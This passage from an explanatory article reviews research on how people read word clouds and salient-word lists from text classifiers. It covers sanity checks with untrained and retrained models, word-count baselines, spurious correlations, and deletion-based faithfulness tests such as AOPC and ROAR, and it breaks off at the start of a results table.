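In the group with random scores, a word's rating moved towards the score of the word to its left if the two formed a phrase. A bright red "New" would thus make a moderately red "York" seem more important. If the two words didn't form a phrase, the rating moved away from the neighbour's score, so a bright red word would make a moderately red one after it seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues counted two words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and were in the eighth of word pairs most inclined to occur together.

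The evidence for these effects is weaker than for word length. Two of the three significant results had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049, close to the usual limit of 0.05. In the SHAP group, the neighbour on the right affected ratings of words within phrases, pulling some towards its own score and pushing others away. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof that such effects exist and don't claim that the same effects will occur in other settings.

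A word cloud separates words from their neighbours in the original text and puts them beside others by accident. For example, "not" may end up beside "good" only because it fit the gap. The experiments used sentences, so we can't tell from them whether accidental neighbours in a cloud change how people judge a word.

### Judging the size of a word

In a word cloud, only the height of the font is supposed to carry information, but a word's area depends on its length too. If all letters were equally wide, area would be proportional to the number of letters times the square of the font size:

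| Word | Letters | Font size | Relative area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| disappointed | 12 | 20 | 12 × 20² = 4,800 |
| slow | 4 | 30 | 4 × 30² = 3,600 |

Readers can misread a word cloud if they judge a word's score by the area it covers. When font size is proportional to score, "disappointed" covers more of the page than "slow" even if "slow" has a 50% higher score, because "disappointed" has more letters. Area also exaggerates differences between words of the same length, because doubling the font size quadruples the area.

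In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues measured how often this causes mistakes. They ran 12 experiments with a total of 301 crowdworkers, to whom they explained the difference between font size and area. In most of these experiments, participants saw a cloud with two highlighted words and were asked to click the one in the larger font. Sometimes that word was also the longer, wider or taller one, and sometimes the other word was. The table gives the share of correct answers when the font sizes differed least, generally by 5%.

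| What differed besides font size | Larger font on the bigger-looking word | Larger font on the smaller-looking word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of letters (English words) | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| Width, with the same number of letters | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| Number of letters, with the same width | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Tall or low letters (made-up words) | 97.4% | 68.4% |

Long words seem to mislead people because they are wide, since the number of letters made no difference when width was constant. Tall letters, such as "h" and "g", had a stronger effect. But the test compared words full of such letters with words that had none, and only about 3.3% of the English words in the study's collection have none.

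These errors mostly disappeared when the font sizes differed more. With English words of different lengths and a 15% difference in font size, participants were right 99.2% of the time whichever word was longer. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the biases are consistent but surprisingly small. People did worse when they had to find the largest word in a whole cloud, which is closer to how people use clouds. With made-up words and a 5% difference in font size, they found the largest word 88.8% of the time if it was longer than the next-largest words and 65.8% of the time if it was shorter.

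Putting every word in a coloured box fixed the problem with width. The boxes all had the same width before scaling, so their size depended only on font size. Accuracy was then about 91% whether or not the word in the larger font was naturally wider. But the boxes made the cloud uglier, and many people use clouds for their looks.

Outside experiments, people usually read word clouds without instructions. *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs* (Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues) cites a survey of 4,306 users of Wordle, a popular program for making word clouds. About half didn't understand what font size meant, and many thought the colours had a meaning, although the program assigned them arbitrarily. Font size in most clouds shows how often a word occurs, so without a clear caption, readers may mistake a cloud of a classifier's salience scores for a summary of the texts.

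### Clouds, bars and lists

Whether a different display would work better depends on what people need from it. In *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017) compared four ways of showing a word's value: font size, strength of colour, a bar under the word, and a circle beside it. They combined each with three layouts: rows, columns, and the scattered arrangement of a typical word cloud.

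In the first study, 60 people estimated how much larger one word's value was than another's. Their estimates were more accurate with bars and circles than with font size or colour, and least accurate with the scattered layout. Readers who want to know whether "refund" scored twice as high as "broken" should therefore get a bar chart.

The second study asked another 60 people to find a given word among 50. Here people were about 1.2 seconds faster on average with font size and colour, mainly because words with high values stood out. They also found words in the top left about 1.6 seconds sooner than words in the bottom right, even though position had no meaning in these displays.

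The next two studies more closely resembled reading a classifier's word list. In one, 150 people had ten seconds to match 24 words from medical reviews to one of four specialties. In the other, 150 people imagined working for an insurance company and looked for patients' complaints in 24 words displayed for 30 seconds, then wrote down the problems they had noticed. Felix and colleagues had planted words for four problems: bad manners, mistakes, waiting times and money.

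No way of showing the values was clearly best in either study. Participants in the insurance task found between 55% and 75% of the planted problems on average, depending on the display, and a display without values did no worse than the others. Participants were more likely to report a problem if its words had high values. This last result came from an unplanned analysis, but it fits earlier experiments in which people remembered large words better than small ones. If a classifier relies on something odd that has a low value in the cloud, a reader could easily miss it.

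Grouping related words made a much bigger difference. Hearst and colleagues gave 57 people a game in which words such as "menu", "waiter" and "tablecloth" were clues to an unseen word, "restaurant". Each display contained 25 clues to five unseen words, which players had 15 seconds to guess. They guessed 1.37 fewer of these words with Wordle clouds than with columns that each held the clues to one word.

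Eye tracking of ten other people suggests why. In the columns, their eyes moved to another clue for the same answer about twice as often as to a clue for a different one. In the clouds, their eyes moved to a clue for a different answer about four times as often as to one for the same answer. Among the players, 93% preferred the columns for the task and 83% preferred how they looked.

The advantage probably came from the grouping rather than the columns, since Felix and colleagues found no clear benefit from columns of ungrouped words. Grouping could also help people read a classifier's word list. "Posting", "Host" and "Re" are easier to recognise as parts of a message header when they appear side by side than when they are scattered through a cloud. However, someone has to choose the groups, and a researcher who sorts the words by meaning may put these under "other".

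Word clouds are still reasonable for a quick first look. *Word Clouds as Common Voices* (2025) attributes their lasting appeal to how they compress a large collection of texts into something people can take in at a glance, though it also notes their well-known limits for analysis. The results on matching and discovering topics support this use, because font size did about as well as more precise displays in those tasks. A developer can use a cloud to pick words for further tests, and people have used clouds to repair classifiers. For comparing scores, Felix and colleagues' results favour columns with bars.

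### Familiar words as confirmation

Readers usually come to a list with an idea of what the classifier should have learned. Suppose the top words for a company's complaints classifier include "refund", "broken", "waiting" and "webform". The first three look like proof that it recognises complaints. "Webform" doesn't fit, so the reader may dismiss it as noise or find a harmless explanation, such as customers complaining about the website.

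Readers can give familiar words too much weight. Suppose a classifier is either sound or relies on a footer that a company's complaints page adds to messages, which contains the word "webform". Words like "refund" could appear on the list in both cases, because they occur in the same messages as the footer. Suppose each of ten such words has a 90% chance of being listed if the classifier is sound and an 80% chance if it relies on the footer, while "webform" has a 2% chance if the classifier is sound and a 40% chance if it relies on the footer.

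If the two possibilities are equally likely at first and the words appear independently, the ten familiar words favour the sound classifier by (0.9 / 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1. "Webform" alone favours the faulty one by 0.40 / 0.02, or 20 to 1. The whole list therefore favours the faulty classifier by about 6 to 1, but a reader who counts sensible words would conclude that the classifier is sound, because ten of the eleven look right.

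Schuff and colleagues' first study gives direct evidence, in its ratings of strongly positive and negative words, that expectations affect how people read highlights. But its participants judged single words and didn't have to decide whether a classifier was sound. For whole lists, the evidence comes mostly from how researchers interpret their own results, as when Tan and Kok explain their low-risk cloud in terms of interest rates.

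A test from topic-model research suggests a way to check such interpretations. A topic model sorts the words of a collection into topics without using labels, and researchers usually judge a topic by reading its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested whether these lists mean anything to people. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffled the six. If the topic is coherent, people should be able to spot the intruder.

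Finding the word that doesn't belong is harder than judging whether a list makes sense, because the reader can be wrong. Chang and colleagues also found that topic models that predicted unseen text better could produce less meaningful topics. So, at least for topic models, a list's apparent sense is a poor guide to how well the model works. The scores can't be at fault here, because a word's probability is part of the topic model itself.

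Experts who review a classifier's list could take a similar test. The psychiatrists in Choi and colleagues' study, for instance, could have rated a list that mixed the classifier's words with words from a word-count baseline. If they had rated both kinds equally highly, their approval would have shown only that the words suited the topic.

### Do highlights help people predict a model?

Another way to test readers' understanding is to ask them when the model will be right. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, did this with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none of whom had a background in machine learning. The model was VGG-16, a convolutional network that identified birds in photographs. Eight groups of participants each saw the network's predictions with a different type of explanation, and a ninth group saw only the predictions.

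Akula and Zhu measured trust with two percentages:

justified positive trust = share of the network's correct answers that the person expected to be correct

justified negative trust = share of its wrong answers that the person expected to be wrong

The measure of reliance is the sum of two scores, people's accuracy at predicting whether the network is right when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who always expects the network to be right scores 100% and 0%, and someone who flips a coin scores about 50% on each. Both totals come to about 100%, so always trusting the network scores no better than guessing. Only people who can tell the network's right answers from its wrong ones score higher.

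Five groups saw highlighted parts of the image, produced by LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or one of three other methods. Their trust and reliance didn't differ significantly from those of the group without explanations. People did significantly better with two other types of explanation, one showing how much a concept such as stripes mattered to the prediction and the other showing what change to the image would have changed the prediction.

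People also found the highlights unhelpful. On a scale from 0 to 9, their average usefulness ratings were between 1.5 and 2.1, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three types of explanation without highlights. In another test, people compared the reliability of three networks of different quality. Those who saw highlights did no better than those who saw only predictions.

These results don't justify the paper's title. Akula and Zhu call all five highlighting methods "attention based", but none of them displays attention weights, and VGG-16 has no attention step. Other researchers recommend LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation instead of attention. The experiment also can't show whether highlights are faithful, because Akula and Zhu assumed that they were. They chose images because earlier studies had found that the highlights matched what mattered to the network.

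The finding that highlights didn't help is uncertain. The study split 180 people into nine groups of about 20, which is enough to detect a large benefit but could miss a modest one. The paper gives the satisfaction ratings but no figures for trust or reliance, so readers can't tell how large a benefit the data would rule out. People may also use highlighted words differently from highlighted patches of a bird, because words already have meanings.

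But the design would work well for salient-word lists. Some people would see the classifier's list, some a list based on word counts, and some no list. Everyone would then read new texts and predict which ones the classifier would get wrong. If the classifier's list didn't lead to better predictions than the word-count list, readers would have learned little from it about that classifier that they couldn't have learned from the labelled texts.

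## Would the list look different if the model had learned something else, or nothing?

A list can describe what a classifier has learned only if a different classifier would produce a different list. Researchers can check this by remaking the list from a model that has learned nothing, from a retrained copy of the same model, and from word counts alone.

### A model that has learned nothing

The comparison with an untrained model comes from research on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made the heatmaps again. A heatmap that stays the same can't reflect anything the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95%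 of their training images but could only guess on new ones, so their heatmaps should look different from those of a network that has learned to recognise digits.

Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave the same heatmaps no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Its heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that needs no trained model.

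Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the heatmap, and the scores still ranked the pixels similarly if one ignored their signs. With the signs included, the correlation between old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, which is the same picture before and after randomisation.

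The same thing can happen with words. Suppose each entry of a token's gradient in a random model is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Gradient times input then averages zero for each word, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of the word's vector. A researcher who pools the signed scores gets only noise, but one who pools their absolute values, as SHAP software does by default, gets a ranking of words by vector length. Another random model with the same word vectors would produce the same ranking.

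*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the test also depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Even guided backpropagation passed this version, because it highlighted whichever object the network had to name. A researcher could test word lists the same way, by training one classifier to predict the star rating of product reviews and another to predict the type of product. If the two lists were nearly the same, neither would reveal much about its classifier.

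#### Untrained text classifiers

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the test to text. They used financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and short biographies, from which the classifier had to predict a person's profession. For each dataset they trained four classifiers, based on BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They then took the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in a text under each of two models and computed

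overlap = number of tokens in both sets / number of tokens in either set

Two random quarters of a long text overlap by about 14% on this measure. An overlap of 68% means the sets share about four in five of their tokens. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and model. SmoothGrad is a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the text.

| Method | Trained and untrained model | Two trained models |
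| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 69% | 68% |
| SmoothGrad | 64% | 67% |
| Integrated Gradients | 50% | 56% |
| SHAP | 29% | 65% |

When tokens were ranked by gradient norm, a trained classifier's top tokens overlapped as much with an untrained classifier's as with another trained classifier's. For one headline about falling Nokia shares, the trained and untrained classifiers had the same top eight tokens: "down", "friday", "shares", "euros", "nokia", "hit", a comma and a full stop.

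The untrained classifiers were only partly random, however, because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers that turn the encoder's output into a class. They kept the trained classifier's encoder, which had already learned much about English from large text collections, and the gradient passes through that encoder to reach the words. The three gradient methods also ignored sign, because the researchers used the length of each token's score vector. A token could therefore switch from supporting a class to opposing it and keep its rank.

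These are good reasons not to conclude that gradients don't depend on the model. But many researchers make their lists this way, with gradient norms from a fine-tuned BERT. They can't assume that the listed words reflect what the model learned from fine-tuning, since many of the same words might have ranked high without it.

SHAP did much better, with an overlap of 29% between trained and untrained models. The one large exception was RoBERTa on full film reviews, at 85%. The untrained classifier's prediction did not change until almost every token was removed, so SHAP had almost nothing to explain.

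Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that the scores worked on untrained models. For an untrained BERT on film-review sentences, changing the decision took removing 26% of the tokens in SHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. This criticism seems mistaken. An untrained network still makes decisions, some words affect them more than others, and a faithful method ought to find those words. It would be a problem if the method found the same words in the trained network.

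#### Words that score zero for any classifier

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested input marginalisation, a removal method meant to avoid ungrammatical texts. Instead of deleting a word, it hides the word, uses BERT to suggest replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by how likely BERT considers each one. The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average. If BERT gives the original word a probability of q, then

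score = (1 − q) × (output for the original text − average output for the other replacements)

In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The score for "hot" is therefore almost zero, even if the classifier responds only to that word. The published method converts both outputs to log-odds before subtracting, so the score can be larger if the classifier is very confident. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, the score stayed near zero each time.

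This affects many words, since BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of the words in film-review sentences and 65% of those in longer reading-comprehension texts. A list made by this method will tend to leave out words from stock phrases, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

Pham and colleagues also conclude that the method is insensitive to the classifier in general, but their averages support this less well. After they randomised the last layer, 62% of the tokens in film reviews changed sign, compared with 71% when they scored words by plain deletion. Two unrelated sets of scores would differ in sign roughly half the time, so the scores from both methods changed substantially.

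Researchers now use untrained models to check other kinds of explanation too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is about sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal vectors into many features for people to interpret. Automatic ratings of these features looked meaningful even when the language model's weights were random. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) had more success with a method that looks for small groups of dimensions responding to related words. Its unsupervised search of three untrained models found one candidate group, whose words, including "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo", share no obvious concept.

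### The same model, trained again

Training involves chance because the new layers start from random numbers and the program shuffles the training texts. Two classifiers trained the same way are usually about equally accurate, but their word scores can differ, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found for attention weights.

The right-hand column of the table above comes from such pairs. The two copies agreed on between 88% and 98% of their predictions, depending on the dataset and model, and Zafar and colleagues compared scores only for texts on which they agreed. Even on those texts, the overlap between the copies' top tokens was far from complete. For example, both copies of BERT classified a film-review sentence containing the phrase "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. The top tokens for one copy were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other, they were "heart",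 "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly". A reader would find the second list more sensible, but both copies were the same kind of model, trained on the same data.

Other experiments found less variation. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that a new random start had only a limited effect on BERT's relevance scores, though the effect was larger in long sentences. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, show that how much the scores vary depends heavily on the task. They trained 200 copies of a transformer on each of several datasets, selected copies that were equally accurate, and scored words by layer-wise relevance propagation. They correlated each copy's scores for a text with the average of the other copies' scores.

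In Loncour and colleagues' simplest dataset, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", which determined the class. The correlation was almost perfect, and only the name scored high. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" was the only sign of the second class. For that class, the correlation fell to about 0.7. The correlation also differed between two real tasks, classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics and classifying French articles as news or opinion. The researchers think this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary.

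Agreement of 0.7 is surprisingly high, given that no word in those sentences marks the class. The copies' scores agreed because they all tended to be slightly higher for words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced name. So scores can be fairly stable even when no word marks the class.

#### Scoring sentences instead of words

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) scored whole sentences in full film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using the same four types of model. With SHAP, sentence scores were more stable than word scores under retraining in 8 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and they distinguished trained from untrained models better in 10 of 12. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for two trained copies in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of words was never identical.

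Part of this advantage comes from the small number of sentences. An average film review in their data has ten, so the top quarter is only two or three, and matching three choices is much easier than matching sixty. The comparison with untrained models has the same problem. The trained and untrained models had no top sentence in common in 49% of reviews, but two pairs picked at random from ten sentences have none in common 62% of the time.

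On Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, sentence scores were 4 to 25 percentage points less stable under retraining than word scores for all four models. With Integrated Gradients, sentence scores were also worse at distinguishing trained from untrained models in 10 of the 12 combinations. Scoring sentences instead of words therefore doesn't always help, and it doesn't produce a word list.

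#### Two words that always occur together

Retrained models can produce different lists even if every score is right. Suppose a classifier picks out news stories about Asian markets, and in its training texts "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together. It adds up a weight for each word that is present, subtracts 2, and flags the story if the result is above zero. Training can tell that "Hong Kong" should add 4, but it can't tell how to divide the 4 between the two words. Four training runs might end like this:

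| Model | Weight of "Hong" | Weight of "Kong" | Weight of "yen" | Top of the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 | Hong |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | yen |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3 | Kong |
| D | 6 | −2 | 3 | Hong |

All four models make the same decision on every text in which the two words occur together or not at all. Deletion, SHAP, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (with an empty text as the reference) all return exactly the weights in the table, because the models only add up weights. The lists differ, and each is faithful to its model. But Model B's list is easy to misread, because "yen" is at the top although "Hong" and "Kong" together have more weight.

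The models do differ on other texts. Model C would flag a review of *King Kong*, and the other three would not. A developer could find out which model they had by testing it on a text with only one of the words.

#### Is the method at fault?

Zafar and colleagues treat instability as a failure of the method, reasoning from Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) note that others disagree, because two different procedures can reach the same answer and one might want the explanations to show the difference.

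The requirement may be reasonable, but it doesn't apply to these models, so it's no reason to blame the method. The models agree on 95% of test texts, which is much weaker than giving the same output for every possible text, as *King Kong* shows. Two networks that compute the same function always have the same plain gradients, and the same Integrated Gradients if these are computed exactly. If these scores change after retraining, the networks must have learned different functions. Integrated Gradients had the lowest overlap between pairs of trained models, at 56%, and most of that instability is probably due to real differences between the models. Those differences may not matter, though, since gradients can change a lot without affecting any decision.

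Methods that rely on random samples can produce different lists each time they are run, even on the same model and text. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same BERT classifier and the same film reviews. The top words overlapped less from run to run than the top sentences did, by a median of 62 percentage points. Researchers should therefore run SHAP twice on one model before attributing a changed list to retraining.

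If the instability does come from the models, a list may describe one copy correctly and still be a poor basis for saying what BERT learns from a dataset. Bogaert and colleagues trained copies of a French transformer to tell news from opinion in articles by a Belgian broadcaster. The copies were similarly accurate, but their explanations varied. Bogaert and colleagues recommend describing the whole distribution of explanations instead of choosing one. For a word list, this could be as simple as reporting how many of twenty retrained copies have each word in their top twenty.

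They also tried a logistic regression on hand-chosen linguistic features, which was slightly less accurate but gave the same explanation every time. This stability can also mislead, because logistic regression usually penalizes the squares of the weights. In the "Hong Kong" example, that penalty would always lead to weights of 2 and 2, because 2² + 2² is smaller than the sum of squares for any other split. The list would never change, but the even split would come from the penalty, not the texts.

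All of these experiments compared scores within single texts. Pooling over thousands of texts should even out some of the variation, so pooled lists may be more stable than these results suggest. But pooling can't remove a difference like the one between models A and C, which is the same in every text.

### A list made by counting

The third comparison needs only the labelled texts. Ebert and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) as their baseline for toxic comments. Its formula is

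PMI = log₂ (share of texts with the word that are in the class / share of all texts in the class)

Because PMI ignores how many texts contain the word, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-score, which also depends on that number, n. If p is the share of those texts that are in the class, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word made no difference, then

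z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose that half of a collection of film reviews are negative.

| Word | Reviews with the word | Share negative | PMI | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| turgid | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| awful | 200 | 90% | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| plot | 2,500 | 55% | 0.14 | 5.0 |

PMI ranks "turgid" first based on one review, while the z-score ranks it last and "awful" first. The z-score also ranks "plot" fairly high, because the word appears in 2,500 reviews and a small imbalance across that many is unlikely to be chance.

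If 14 of a classifier's top 20 words are also among the top 20 by z-score, the overlap alone doesn't show whether the classifier learned these associations between words and classes. It may have learned them, since they help it predict the labels. But the saliency scores may instead reflect little of what the classifier learned, and pooling them may simply have picked out the words typical of each class, as in word clouds made from random weights.

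Gardner and colleagues show that the innocent explanation is plausible. They studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each answer, they chose the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the classifier each word on its own. On SNLI, a large dataset, the high-scoring words raised the classifier's probability for their answer by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the low-scoring ones did. The difference was only 2.2 points on a dataset about a hundred times smaller. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, but the classifiers had clearly learned some of the patterns in the word counts.

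To help separate the two explanations, a researcher can pool an untrained model's scores over the same texts, sorted into the same groups. If the resulting list overlaps with the word-count list as much as the trained classifier's list does, training can't be the reason for the overlap. But if a word is only on the trained classifier's list and changing it affects many decisions, that list includes something that counting missed. This happened when gradient scores beat PMI at finding words that changed a toxicity classifier's output.

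### Is every word that predicts the label a shortcut?

Gardner and colleagues argue that a classifier that has learned the word counts has not learned the right thing. In their view, no single word should give any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. Someone who knows English wouldn't judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They therefore call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, though they accept that such correlations are useful to somebody who only wants to classify reviews accurately.

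They also explain why such correlations are so common. Imagine a person who collects examples for a dataset in which "amazing" should be equally common in both classes. Whenever the person comes across a negative example with "amazing", they reject it with probability r and draw another. The share of examples with "amazing" that are positive is then

share positive = 1 / (2 − r)

When r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, which nobody would notice in a small dataset. But z grows with the square root of the number of examples, and it passes 3 after about 3,250 examples with the word. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance and makes it easier for a model to learn.

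On this view, a list headed by "horrible" and "good" is weak evidence that a classifier understands sentiment. It might even be evidence against this, if the classifier reacts to those words the same way in every context. The list can't be used to tell whether it does, because each word has only one entry.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations are not all alike. In reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" can predict a positive review. But in "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. A classifier that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new texts than one that relies on "amazing".

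Eisenstein separates two properties that a word count can't tell apart. A word is informative if it helps to predict the label, and the label is invariant to a word if changing the word wouldn't change the correct label. "Pizza" is informative although the label is invariant to it. The reverse is also possible. Suppose that a dataset consists of these four sentences in equal numbers:

| Sentence | Label |
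| --- | --- |
| It is delicious | positive |
| It isn't delicious | negative |
| It is disappointing | negative |
| It isn't disappointing | positive |

Across the four sentences that combine "is" or "isn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing", every word appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, so PMI and z are zero and a word-count list would be empty. But changing either word in a pair always reverses the label, so a classifier has to use both words to get all four sentences right.

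This is the kind of dataset that Gardner and colleagues want, but it has to be perfectly balanced. If people write "isn't disappointing" even slightly less often than "isn't delicious", some of the words become informative. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in a real dataset will correlate with the label, so calling all these correlations spurious doesn't help find the dangerous ones. Finding those takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that an actor's name shouldn't decide whether a review is positive.

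A reader of a salient-word list can ask whether changing each word should change the label. The answer is easy for "pizza" and "delicious" but harder for "not". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious features in language are words on which the label does depend, so a model that ignored them would make mistakes. If "not" is high on the list for negative reviews, the classifier may be handling negation correctly, or it may be counting every "not" as evidence of a negative review.

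## Does deleting the listed words change the model's decisions?

A deletion test removes the listed words and checks whether the classifier's output changes, as it should if the classifier relies on them. Many researchers use this test to argue that their salience scores are faithful. The result is easy to misread because removing almost any words can change the output, and a text with missing words is unlike the texts the classifier was trained on.

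### Two scores for one text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, define the two usual scores. Let p be the classifier's probability for the class that it chose for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone)

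A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the top words takes away the evidence for the model's prediction. It should have low sufficiency, despite the name, because the top words alone should keep the probability close to its original value.

Suppose that a classifier gives the ten-word review "The plot is dreadful and the acting is awful too" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and that a salience method ranks "dreadful" first and "awful" second.

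| Top words | p without them | p with them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (10%) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 (20%) | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 5 (50%) | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Removing "dreadful" changes the probability little because "awful" remains and supports the same prediction. This is one reason to average the drop in probability over removals of different numbers of words. The average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. On a plot of probability against the number of words removed, it measures the area between the curve and a flat line at the starting probability. The area is larger when a ranking puts the influential words first, because the curve falls earlier.

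An insertion test instead starts from a text with words missing, puts the top words back and measures how far the probability recovers.

### Testing a whole list

These scores test a ranking within one text. To test a pooled list, Mor and colleagues remove only the listed words, from every text of the class. Let dᵢ be the text d without any of the first i words on a list of k words. The list's score is

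AOPC = 1/(k + 1) × average over texts of Σᵢ [p(d) − p(dᵢ)]

where i runs from 1 to k.

This score depends on both how strongly a word affects a text and how many texts contain it. A word that occurs in 90% of the texts and lowers the probability by 0.02 when removed has an average drop of 0.018 across all texts, which is larger than the 0.012 for a word that lowers it by 0.6 but occurs in only 2% of them. A list full of words like "the" can therefore score as well as a list of strong cues. That may be why scores barely differed between pooling rules whose lists looked so different.

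The drop after deleting the listed words also needs to be compared with the drop after deleting random words, a comparison Tan and Kok did not report for their deletion test. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), removing the words that a version of SHAP ranked highest lowered a small model's probability by an average of 0.664, but removing words in random order also lowered it, by 0.195.

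Random words from the vocabulary are a weak control for a whole list. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so twenty random ones would appear in few texts, and removing them would change almost no decisions. A fairer control pairs each listed word with an unlisted word that occurs in about as many texts of the class. If "refund" (listed) and "parcel" (unlisted) each occur in 120 complaints and removing "refund" changes far more decisions, frequency can't explain the difference.

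Mor and colleagues used two other baselines. One ranks words by the share of texts containing them that belong to the class, and the other reverses the researchers' own ranking. Like PMI, the first favours rare words, whose removal can hardly affect the model's decisions. Neither baseline uses words matched to the listed words in frequency.

### Texts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that the shortened texts are unlike any in the classifier's training data. Without its top five words, the review above might read "The is and the is". If the classifier's output changes, it may be because the deleted words were evidence for its decision or because the remaining text is strange.

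Hase and colleagues think this version of the objection is too weak. For a given trained model, removing the words clearly caused the output to change, so they question what the new output depends on. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with the mask token, which is then the whole text. The classifier never saw that token while learning the task, so its answer depends largely on its random starting values and its designers' choices.

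Suppose two training runs both give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The word's importance, which is the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about "delightful". Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from the data.

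Any deletion score also depends partly on how the researcher removes the words. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on film-review sentences and on pairs of sentences, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were less unlike those the model was trained on. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token, or left them in place but blocked all attention to them. With BERT on film-review sentences, setting the tokens' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. With RoBERTa on the same sentences, cutting the tokens out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

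#### Retraining after deletion

One response is to retrain the classifier on texts with the same words removed, so that the texts it is tested on resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the 10% of tokens ranked most important in each text, train a new classifier on the masked texts, and measure its performance. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those from masking random tokens.

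Redundant words can spoil this test. If "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it", the retrained classifier can do just as well using "liked". Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the scores after each round with the retrained classifier, so that "liked" can move to the top of the list and be masked next. On discharge notes of possible diabetes patients, only this version of the test showed that gradient scores were faithful.

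The table gives some of the results. A score of 0 means masking the top tokens hurt performance no more than masking random ones. A score of 100 would mean performance immediately fell to its level when every token is masked. A negative score means masking the top tokens hurt performance less than masking random ones.

| Texts | BiLSTM, attention | BiLSTM, gradient norm | BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
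| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
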